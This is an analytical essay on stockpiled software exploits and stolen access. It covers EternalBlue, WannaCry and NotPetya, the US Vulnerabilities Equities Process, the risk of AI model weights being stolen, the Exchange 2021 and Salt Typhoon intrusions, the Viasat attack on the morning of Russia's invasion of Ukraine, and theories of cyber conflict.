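The NSA lost EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, when someone stole it, whereas Stuxnet's makers lost their zero-days by using them. Within three months of EternalBlue's publication, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea and Russia had used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

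The flaw was in an old version of the Windows program that shares files and printers over a network. When the program converted lists of file attributes from one format to another, an arithmetic error could make it set aside too little memory for the converted list. This allowed a buffer overflow like Harbour's. The attacker didn't need a password, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

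The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post report, relies partly on former NSA employees who spoke anonymously. The agency used EternalBlue for more than five years, about the median life of an exploit in RAND's data. Early on, it crashed so many target computers that it was nicknamed "EternalBlueScreen", and operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. One former employee said a target who discovered the exploit could have used it against the entire Defense Department after getting into just one machine on the network.

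### The theft and the leak

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers group published NSA exploits for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. It also tried to auction other tools, but found no buyer.

It is still unclear how the group got them. Fortune (2016) reported that the officials heading the investigation had discounted both a leaker like Edward Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters. The FBI found that Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, had taken huge amounts of classified data over many years, allegedly including almost the whole library of hacking tools. His tools were identical to the leaked ones, but prosecutors charged him with stealing and keeping secrets, not with passing them on.

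The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to have NSA tools. By March 2016, a Chinese group called Buckeye was reportedly using a variant of DoublePulsar, an implant that the NSA installed with exploits like EternalBlue. The security company Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have copied it from an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, since each attack sends the victim a copy.

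| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft publishes a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm starts to spread |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft offers the fix for Windows XP and other unsupported versions |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins in Ukraine |

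The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, but it isn't clear when. A former official told the Post that the Obama administration decided to alert the affected companies after the August leak, because the exploits had by then lost much of their intelligence value. Either Microsoft learned of this flaw in August and took seven months to publish a fix, or it learned later and the NSA left Windows users exposed while outsiders had the exploit.

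The April leak was worse than announcing the flaw would have been, because it included a finished exploit that even a novice could use. Within weeks, other people had installed DoublePulsar on more than 200,000 computers.

### What the attacks cost

WannaCry encrypted files on more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. It was a worm, so each infected computer automatically attacked others.

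EternalBlue probably explains most of WannaCry's damage. Symantec found that an earlier version without the exploit had infected only a handful of organisations in the previous months. The attack could have been much worse, but a researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

The damage from NotPetya is harder to attribute to the stolen exploits. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no real way to get their files back. The attackers first distributed it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread inside company networks using two stolen NSA exploits, EternalBlue and one other, as well as passwords it found on infected machines. The passwords let it reach even computers with Microsoft's fix, so the attack would probably have been serious without the NSA's exploits, though smaller.

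The damage estimates are rough:

| Attack | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, worldwide | $4 billion, later $8 billion | Cyence, a company that models cyber risk |
| WannaCry, England's health service | £92 million | the UK's health department |
| NotPetya, worldwide | $850 million | Cyence, within weeks of the attack |
| NotPetya, worldwide | more than $10 billion | the White House |

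Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attacks, confirmed the White House figure to Wired in 2018. The figure is more credible than Cyence's early estimate, since the drug company Merck alone lost about $870 million. But nobody has published a full calculation for it, and it covers all of NotPetya's damage, including damage it did by using stolen passwords.

EternalBlue has also been blamed for damage it didn't cause. In 2019, the New York Times linked it to an attack that froze thousands of Baltimore city government computers. Nicole Perlroth, one of the reporters, later wrote that EternalBlue had not been responsible.

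### What the NSA gained

The public evidence for the benefits is much weaker. One former employee told the Post that the intelligence haul was "unreal", and another compared using the exploit to "fishing with dynamite". The NSA didn't comment. No public document names a target, a secret learned or a decision that the intelligence changed.

The former employees were in a position to know, but they were also defending work that they or their colleagues had done. The NSA's behaviour is some evidence that they were right. It spent years improving the exploit and kept it despite knowing the danger, which it is unlikely to have done for a tool that produced little intelligence. But this doesn't show how much the intelligence was worth to the United States. The NSA may value secrets more highly than the rest of the government does, because its job is to collect them, and it didn't have to pay for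 damage to foreign hospitals.

Public evidence is biased against the NSA because the thousands of victims of a leaked exploit can add up their losses, while outsiders can't measure what a successful spying operation gained. Outsiders can still judge how carelessly the agency stored its tools and how quickly it warned Microsoft, but they can't tell whether five years of intelligence was worth more than the damage. An official with access to the secret record could make a better attempt, but would still have to guess what the NSA could have learned by other means.

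### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

For years, the NSA used its own process to decide whether to tell software makers about flaws it found. In 2014, the Obama administration set up a review involving several agencies, now known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. The Trump administration published the VEP's charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

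Under the charter, an agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. If other agencies object, a review board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, but also from civilian departments such as State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

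Under the charter's criteria for defence, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether owners would install a patch. For offence, it considers how valuable the flaw is for spying, law enforcement or war, and whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers what would happen to relations with companies and other countries if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

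Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw, even if the board would want it disclosed.

Officials say the government discloses most of the vulnerabilities it finds. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, put the share at about 90 percent, and slides from a panel on Ablon and Bogart's findings give a figure of more than 91 percent for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities".

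These percentages are a poor measure of risk because they count every flaw equally, and the few flaws an agency keeps may be the most dangerous. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that flaws in widely used software can provide some of the best intelligence because they may open up more targets. The same flaws also put the most people at risk. Such a tally might even count EternalBlue as a success, since the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

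### The assumption that nobody else will find it

The NSA describes a flaw that is safe to keep as "nobody but us". This can mean that only the NSA is likely to find the flaw, or that only the NSA could use it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave an example of the second kind, a weakness in encryption that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. A rival who learned of that weakness would still need the supercomputers. Others might not have found the flaw behind EternalBlue for years, but anyone with a copy of the exploit could run it on an ordinary computer.

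The case for keeping flaws depends largely on how rarely others find them. Clary, writing a month before EternalBlue leaked, argued that if the government's flaws are like the ones in RAND's study, the VEP could disclose almost nothing and still be working well. Each disclosure also gives up access to a legitimate target and may reveal how an agency works. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until spring 2017, called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament".

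Theft undermines this argument because it doesn't depend on rediscovery. A flaw that no outsider would find in a hundred years is as easy to steal as one they would find next month, if both are in the same library. A thief who copies the library gets every flaw in it, so backups in unrelated parts of the code don't help.

Suppose the theft of an exploit would cause $10 billion of damage, and the chance of theft is 2 percent a year. Keeping the exploit then costs an average of $200 million a year, even if the chance of rediscovery is zero. A government that cares only about damage at home, and expects a tenth of the total to fall there, would put the cost at $20 million a year and be much more willing to keep the exploit. The 2 percent and the one-tenth are invented, and nobody outside the government has good figures for either.

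The best-known criticism came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates one danger, since a thief can copy an exploit, unlike a missile, for everyone in the world. It also leaves out that Microsoft wrote the flawed code and at first gave the fix only to customers who had supported versions of Windows or paid for extra support.

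Earlier disclosure wouldn't have saved everyone. Many owners still hadn't installed the fix when WannaCry struck. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the NSA and Microsoft had done their part but that no senior official had warned the public how serious the flaw was. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, owners would have had five years to update. Users of Windows XP would have got the fix for free, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. (Most of WannaCry's victims ran the newer Windows 7, so this would have helped only some of them.)

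Theft can leave the holder worse off than if it had never had the weapon. If the NSA had never found the flaw, someone else might have, but North Korea and Russia probably would not have had a polished exploit for it in spring 2017. Whether the United States lost overall depends on the value of the secret intelligence it gathered with the exploit. Ukraine and most of WannaCry's victims more clearly lost, because they bore the damage and got little or nothing from the spying.

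The VEP may not suit the number of flaws that AI models now find. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming increase in discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States decides which ones to keep secret. A board that reviews flaws one by one can handle a few hundred a year more easily than tens of thousands. The "nobody but us" assumption also becomes harder to believe if rivals' models are likely to find the same flaws.

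### Stealing an AI model

An AI company's equivalent of the NSA's library is its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Someone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), hostile groups could use a stolen model without supervision and bypass its safeguards.

Current security at OpenAI and Anthropic is probably not good enough to stop a determined state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers.

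Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, so the exact rating is uncertain. But Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report supports the main point. In it, the company describes sophisticated insiders, and governments that attack with chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and says that no leading developer meets that standard.

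A state could therefore use one perishable advantage to get another. It might have saved zero-days for years, and stealing the weights of a rival's best model would be a good reason to use them. Even intelligence agencies have trouble keeping state hackers out of their networks. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI-driven tool to get into CIA and FBI networks.

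Outsiders have already got access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos through a contractor. A company can cut off this kind of access once it notices, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

AI model weights are harder to steal and use than an exploit, mainly because they are larger. The WannaCry file was 3.64 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, about 275,000 times as much. Copying it out at 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours, which gives the owner a chance to notice the theft or to limit outgoing data.

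The thief then needs computers that can run the model. A server with eight large AI chips has just over a million megabytes of fast memory, and this model's weights alone would fill nearly all of it. Two or three such servers, at several hundred thousand dollars each, might be enough to run a few copies, if the thief also has engineers who can write or steal the necessary software. A state can easily afford that. To run thousands of copies, as the developer does for its customers, it would need a data centre and a supply of chips, which US export controls make harder for China to get. The need for hardware gives weights some protection, as in Hayden's supercomputer example, but only against large-scale use. A few copies could be enough to search for flaws in one important product.

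Microsoft could release a patch against EternalBlue, but no patch can disable stolen model weights. The developer loses its monopoly but still has its model. If it knows about the theft, it can use the model to find and fix the flaws that the thief's copy could exploit.

The victim of a theft may not know that its model has been stolen. Microsoft might not have been warned about EternalBlue in time if the Shadow Brokers hadn't announced themselves, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. The usual estimate of a seven-month American lead comes from comparing models that people outside the companies can test. If China had secretly copied an American model on the day its developer finished it, the lead in that model's abilities would be zero, but the published comparison would still show seven months.

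The stolen model would become outdated, however, when the American developer trained a better one. The thief would then have to steal again or learn to improve the model it had. A stolen model can help with that by writing research code or producing training data for another model. How much of its lead the developer regains depends on whether the thief also has the chips and researchers to build on what it stole.

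Better security would also slow the leader down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic. Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could delay new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more, which would at least keep a careful company from falling behind a careless American competitor.

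## Microsoft Exchange in 2021: access that outlasted the vulnerability

Installing Microsoft's fix in March 2017 protected a computer from later attacks with EternalBlue. Four years later, organisations that ran Microsoft Exchange Server, a program that handles email, on their own machines could install a fix and still have intruders inside. The attackers had used four zero-days to break in before the fix existed and had left themselves another way in.

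### From a few targets to thousands

The attacks began on a small scale. In an April 2026 announcement, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, the US Justice Department alleged that Chinese contract hackers started exploiting Exchange in late 2020. In January and February 2021, attackers got into email accounts and installed *web shells*, small programs that let an outsider control a server.

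Microsoft disclosed the attacks and published a fix on 2 March. Microsoft's *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021) calls the attacks "limited and targeted" and attributes them to a group the company named Hafnium. Other groups may also have had the zero-days, since an April 2021 Justice Department statement says that "certain hacking groups" used them before the fix.

Many other attackers began exploiting the flaws once they were public. Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) predicted that attacks would keep increasing as attackers automated them. This fits Schneier's curve from 2000, in which the danger to most users rises after the first holder loses its monopoly on the flaw.

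The number of victims is uncertain. Eight days after the disclosure, the blogger garwarner wrote in *Microsoft Exchange* (2021) that Microsoft had accused Hafnium of compromising 30,000 servers, which doesn't fit the company's description of the attacks as limited. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, gave a better figure in April 2026, when he said the campaign had compromised more than 12,700 US organisations. His figure excludes victims abroad, and investigators may not always have been able to tell Hafnium's break-ins from those of the groups that followed.

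The period from the first alleged attack to the fix was between two and five months, well below the 312-day average that Bilge and Dumitras found for zero-day attacks. The attackers must have found or obtained the flaws earlier, but the public record doesn't show when.

### Closing the flaw and removing the intruder

Patching doesn't remove a web shell, because it is a separate program, like the implant in the Harbour example. If the owner deletes the web shell but leaves the server unpatched, another attacker can use the same flaw to install a new one. Exchange owners had to patch the server and delete the web shell, then search the rest of the network for anything else the intruder had installed.

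Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers in March, with help from detection tools and government advice, but hundreds of the shells were still on American servers at the end of the month. One early group had given each of its web shells a different name and location, which may have made them harder to find.

The FBI then got a court's permission to remove that group's remaining web shells itself. According to an FBI notice, on 13 April it copied and deleted them from as many servers as it could, by sending a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. It tried to notify the owners afterwards.

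| Response | What it stopped | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's fix, 2 March 2021 | new break-ins through the four flaws, where owners installed it | web shells already on the server |
| Owners' clean-ups, March 2021 | access through the web shells they found | web shells they missed |
| The FBI's operation, 13 April 2021 | access through one group's remaining web shells | unpatched flaws and any other hacking tools |

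None of these measures recovered the stolen email. Owners and the FBI had removed most of the known web shells within six weeks, so the case is better evidence of lasting loss from theft than of lasting access. But an intruder who controlled a mail server could have moved to other machines before anyone deleted the web shell, and the FBI didn't look for that.

Microsoft thought that attackers had probably planted some of their access for later use. This makes sense if they expected owners to patch soon. Suppose an attacker breaks into 1,000 servers in the last week before a patch, and owners then find a tenth of the remaining implants each month (an invented rate). A year later the attacker still has access to

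1,000 × 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 282 servers

An attacker who reads mail through the flaw for six months but plants nothing loses all access when the owners patch. How much planted access survives the patch depends on how many servers the attacker reached and how well their owners search, and hardly at all on how long the flaw stayed secret. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the future value of planted access would count towards the stakes on the day of the break-in, which makes early use more attractive.

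An AI developer or state with a seven-month lead would have more time than the Exchange attackers had. If it used its lead to break into a rival's networks, the rival wouldn't remove the intruder just by building an equally good model, but it could use that model to hunt for the intruder.

China seems to have suffered little from being exposed. In July 2021, the United States and its partners publicly attributed the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. By then, the attackers had lost four zero-days and the access that server owners and the FBI had removed. Italian police later arrested one alleged contractor, Xu Zewei, in Milan, and Italy extradited him in April 2026, five years after the attacks. He is presumed innocent, and his alleged partner, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

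### Salt Typhoon: years inside the telephone networks

A Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon has kept its access for much longer. The FBI says the group's intrusions into telephone companies date back to at least 2019, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). US agencies began investigating about five years later, in late spring 2024. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued by the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied agencies, describes activity going back to at least 2021, but that activity only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's.

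*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group broke into at least nine major US telephone and internet providers and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. It also got into the systems that companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. An FBI official said the group had stolen information directly from "well over a million Americans".

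Salt Typhoon may have done all this without a single zero-day. The 2025 advisory says investigators had seen the attackers use only publicly known flaws, one of them from 2018, and that the attackers often changed router settings to keep their access. The agencies admit that they often don't know how the attackers first got in, so they could have missed a zero-day. But if they didn't miss one, the attackers got years of access to some of the most valuable targets in the country through flaws that the companies could have patched. In that case, a secret exploit is worth less than the intelligence it brings in, because a patient attacker could get some of that intelligence without it.

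Getting the intruders out has been difficult. T-Mobile, which noticed them early, spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the cable of a compromised system (SC Media, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026).

Other companies' accounts conflict with what officials have said. In December 2024, American agencies said that the hackers probably still had access (The Record, *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*). The same month, AT&T said it saw no activity by state hackers in its networks and Verizon said it had contained the incident, according to Total Telecom. A year later, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence agencies were giving him "conflicting" assessments.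 He believed the hackers were still inside (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed that they were gone.

AT&T's statement could be true even if the hackers still had access, because an intruder who is waiting produces no activity to detect. An independent review would be better evidence. Senator Maria Cantwell says the security company Mandiant carried out such reviews, but that AT&T and Verizon stopped it from giving them to Congress (Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026)). The companies may have a good reason, since a list of weaknesses would help other attackers too, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements.

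Earlier warnings might not have helped much. In 2022, a report for CISA described serious weaknesses in American telephone networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years. In a statement that Gallagher quotes, Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. However, two former officials said that Salt Typhoon didn't get in through SS7, an old telephone protocol that was one of the weaknesses in the report, and used it only for some early reconnaissance.

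Hackers can also return after defenders remove them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that another Chinese group did roughly this. Even complete removal wouldn't recover the stolen information. The FBI's Michael Machtinger said that China would "presumably" keep it forever and combine it with whatever else it steals. Some of it will lose value each year, such as a record of where an official's phone was in 2021, but a record of who called whom could still identify a source ten years later.

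### Whether small gains add up

In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Richard Harknett and Max Smeets argue that gains like these can change the balance of power between states without any single decisive strike. They agree with sceptics that cyberattacks are rarely acts of war and are poor tools of coercion, but object that this view leaves out most of what states do with computers.

They define a *cyber operation* as a series of coordinated actions against a computer or network to achieve a particular objective, such as stealing a company's designs. A *cyber campaign* is a series of coordinated operations whose results accumulate into a *strategic advantage*, meaning a shift in relative power towards the attacker. For example, a state might steal designs for parts of a missile defence system from contractors in several countries and combine them to skip years of development.

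A "slow-bleed" strategy like this has advantages over one big attack. The victim may not notice that the thefts are connected, and may not discover some of them for years. No single theft is serious enough to justify a military response, so having a stronger army doesn't help the victim much. The attacker can also store information until it becomes useful.

The Exchange campaign fits this definition only partly. The US indictment alleges that a Chinese intelligence officer told Xu to get a list of successful break-ins from a second officer, which suggests that someone was coordinating the work. But the use of contractors looks more like a market with one large customer than a plan to shift the balance of power. The Justice Department says that China's contractors break into whatever they can, look for something to sell, and sell to others what the government doesn't want.

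Harknett and Smeets rely mainly on China for evidence of cumulative gain. Their best-known technological example is the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Chinese hackers stole a huge amount of data about it, and China used some of this to make its own fighters harder to detect from the front. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had to rewrite software and redesign communications equipment and antennas.

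Critics doubt that China could do much with such data. Lindsay points out that Western defenders can see petabytes of data going to China but can't easily measure how well China uses them. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compared American and Chinese stealth fighters and concluded that modern weapons are too complex to copy easily, so China gained little relative to the amount it took. Harknett and Smeets reply that not everything worth stealing is as complex as a fighter, and that China may want to learn how to defeat American weapons instead of copying them. That is plausible, but they give no example of a Chinese weapon developed this way.

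Using personal records takes much less skill. In 2014, Chinese hackers stole almost 22 million records of current and former US government employees from the Office of Personnel Management, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints and the details of many background checks. China could combine these with stolen medical, airline and hotel records to follow American officials or find out whom they met. The Exchange hackers allegedly searched a law firm's email for "Chinese sources" and the initials of their own ministry. If such a search turned up an informant's name, China could use it without having a modern aircraft industry. It isn't publicly known whether any of these searches found one.

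Other critics say this is ordinary spying. Joshua Rovner calls it an "intelligence contest", and Lindsay and Erik Gartzke argue that the need for deception limits what anyone can achieve by it. Michael Warner thinks the scale makes a difference, because states can now run so many secret operations at once that their small effects could add up to a large one. Harknett and Smeets agree. Their evidence shows a huge increase in theft, but it doesn't establish that the benefits grew in proportion, since a spy agency that steals a hundred times as many documents may not have enough people who can understand them.

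Their argument also assumes a lot of time. Chinese operations of this kind go back to at least the early 2000s, and China kept finding new ways in as old ones closed. A state with a single seven-month lead would have to take in months what China took over many years, and it would still be analyzing the material afterwards, when its rival had caught up. AI might make the analysis much faster.

The best measure of stolen knowledge would be how much sooner the thief achieved something because of it. Harknett and Smeets quote Robert Farley's estimate that China was some 20 years behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of everyone else. The theft gained China one year if it would otherwise have been 21 years behind, or ten years if it would have been 30 years behind. Farley credits China's progress partly to theft and partly to legal purchases and heavy state investment, and nobody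 can observe how far China would have progressed without the theft.

Comparing industries could give researchers better evidence of whether theft helped Chinese companies catch up. If the companies caught up faster in fields where hackers had stolen a lot than in similar fields where they had stolen little, theft would be a likely reason. The comparison could still mislead, because China presumably steals most in the industries where it also invests most. Researchers would also need a reasonably complete list of what the hackers took and when, which many victims don't know.

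## Viasat: a cyberattack timed to an invasion

The hackers who attacked the American satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022 needed results within hours, because Russia was invading Ukraine that morning. The spies in the Exchange servers and telephone networks, by contrast, could wait years to benefit from what they stole.

### The attack

Viasat's KA-SAT network sold satellite internet to homes and businesses across Europe. Ukrainian military and police units used it too, according to government contracts seen by Reuters (Gulf Today, *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, 2022). At 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv, some modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Starting just over an hour later, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes and didn't reconnect.

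Accounts of the order of events differ. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) put the cyberattack an hour after the first missile strikes, while MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) puts it an hour before the invasion. Either way, the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN device, a machine that lets people connect to a private network remotely. From there they reached the part of the network that controls customers' modems and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, but the attack didn't damage the satellite.

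The device had reportedly been misconfigured, so this wasn't a zero-day in the strict sense. The case is a test of secret access that an attacker prepares and saves for the right moment. Like a stockpiled exploit, such access can stop working before it is used. Viasat's account doesn't date the break-in, so it isn't clear how long the attackers had been waiting.

The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere. The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN* puts the total at about 30,000 modems, which may be too low because Viasat shipped nearly that many replacements and some other modems recovered through remote updates. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote monitoring connection but kept turning.

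Viasat stabilised the network within several days. Repairing the modems took longer, because each one needed a factory reset and it was often quicker to send a new one. Many were still offline more than two weeks later, according to The National Interest's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications*. Ukraine's authorities restored satellite and internet connections within two days, without waiting for Viasat. The government also asked Elon Musk on Twitter for access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which he provided.

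In May 2022, the United States, Britain, the European Union and others blamed Russia for the attack. Britain said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was almost certainly responsible. The program that wiped the modems resembled an earlier one that American agencies had linked to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group.

### What Russia gained

In March 2022, the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people took this to mean that the Ukrainian army had struggled to coordinate its defence.

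Zhora later told Kim Zetter that this was a misunderstanding. In the interview, published in Zero Day as *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he said that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, with satellite links as a backup, and that losing the backup hadn't stopped commanders from coordinating their forces. Zetter checked a recording of the press conference and found that Zhora's original remark wasn't specifically about the military.

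Some readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links once Russia jammed their radios. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it didn't have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phones had kept working.

A government at war has reasons to play down its losses, so Zhora's word isn't conclusive. But the most dramatic report of a communications failure came from the commander of a Ukrainian tank brigade, who told the Washington Post that military communications "were completely paralyzed", and the newspaper attributed this to jamming rather than the cyberattack.

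Kerttunen and colleagues also conclude that the attack had little military effect. They suggest that Russia may have wanted to push Ukraine's leaders onto land lines, which are easy targets for conventional weapons. If so, the attack achieved little, because they were already using land lines. Without access to Russia's plans, though, nobody can say whether the attack did what its planners wanted.

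The cyberattack may even have helped Ukraine. Kerttunen and colleagues credit Starlink with making later precision drone strikes possible. Ukraine would probably have wanted Starlink anyway, since war also destroys ordinary connections, so the attack may only have hastened the request. Russia, meanwhile, had used up its access to Viasat's network. Being blamed for the attack probably did Russia little further harm, because it was already invading the country.

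### Why disruption needs something to make it last

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that cyberattacks are unlikely to achieve much on their own. In his view, writers on the subject consider what an attacker could do but overlook what the attacker would gain. States use force to make an enemy change its behaviour or to take something from it. Cutting off a country's electricity or telephones does neither for long, because engineers repair the damage and the balance of power returns to roughly what it was.

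Disruption therefore matters politically only if the attacker uses it to do something permanent, usually by military force. Gartzke compares disruption to First World War artillery barrages, which cleared enemy trenches, but the infantry still had to break through.

Threatening disruption doesn't work well either. To make the threat believable, the attacker has to show what it can do, and the victim can then fix the weakness. Gartzke calls cyber capabilities "use and lose". The United States could reveal its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without this problem because other countries were slow to counter them.

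The article's main example is Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked the American fleet in 1941 to gain time to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its conquests. Gartzke imagines that Japan's bombs could only have disabled ships for a few days or weeks. The fleet would soon have been back at full strength, so Japan would almost certainly have preferred not to start the war.

The Viasat attack met Gartzke's main condition because Russia had a much stronger army than Ukraine and invaded on the same morning. Many people expected Russia to take Kyiv, according to the Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*. Russia failed to do so and withdrew from the area around the city about five weeks later.

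This doesn't refute Gartzke's argument, which is that disruption needs force to have a lasting effect, not that force is always enough. It doesn't do much to confirm the argument either, because if the attack hardly hampered Ukraine's commanders, it gave the Russian army very little to exploit. A better test would be a disruption that brought a lasting gain without any force. Any lasting benefit from Stuxnet came from what diplomats did with the delay, so it isn't a counterexample, because Gartzke allows for follow-up by means other than force.

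The case suggests two further conditions. The victim has to depend on what the attacker disrupts, and the attacker has to reach its goal before the victim finds a substitute. Ukraine had land lines from the start and other connections within two days, so even a perfectly coordinated army would have had at most two days to exploit the disruption.

Gartzke and Nadiya Kostyuk later tried to explain why Russia's cyberattacks were so much smaller than most experts had predicted. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), they argue that neither cyber conflict nor conventional war directly causes the other. In their view, economic integration makes states less inclined to fight over territory and more inclined to compete over information, so there was no strong reason to expect large-scale cyberattacks alongside a war of conquest.

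### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers another reason why cyberattacks disappoint. Hackers have to work through a system that somebody else built, without being noticed. This forces them to trade off three things:

- *Speed* is how quickly an operation goes from its start to its effect.
- *Intensity* is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches.
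- *Control* is how well the attackers command the system and what happens through it.

Improving one of these tends to make the other two worse. Attackers in a hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes. Attackers who target more machines, or more sensitive ones, run a greater risk of being noticed or of something unexpected happening. Careful attackers need more time.

Maschmeyer's evidence includes two attacks on Ukraine's power grid. For the first, Sandworm emailed an infected attachment to employees of energy companies in May 2014. After someone opened it, the hackers needed five months to reach the equipment that controlled the power supply and 14 more to learn how to operate it. On 23 December 2015, they disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines with calls and later erased data from company computers. About 230,000 people lost power. Staff switched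 the equipment to manual control and restored power within six hours.

A year later, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with a more advanced program that could in theory have damaged equipment. But the hackers had missed a quirk in how the control system read network addresses, so some of the commands never reached their targets. The operators had learned from the first attack and restored power in 75 minutes.

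| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first emails | 19 months | 31 months |
| Intended effect | blackout | blackout and possibly damaged equipment |
| Time until power was back | 6 hours | 75 minutes |

In Maschmeyer's reading, Sandworm aimed for greater intensity in the second attack, and as a result it worked more slowly and had less control. NotPetya, by contrast, took only six months to prepare but spread far beyond Ukraine, even to a Russian state oil company.

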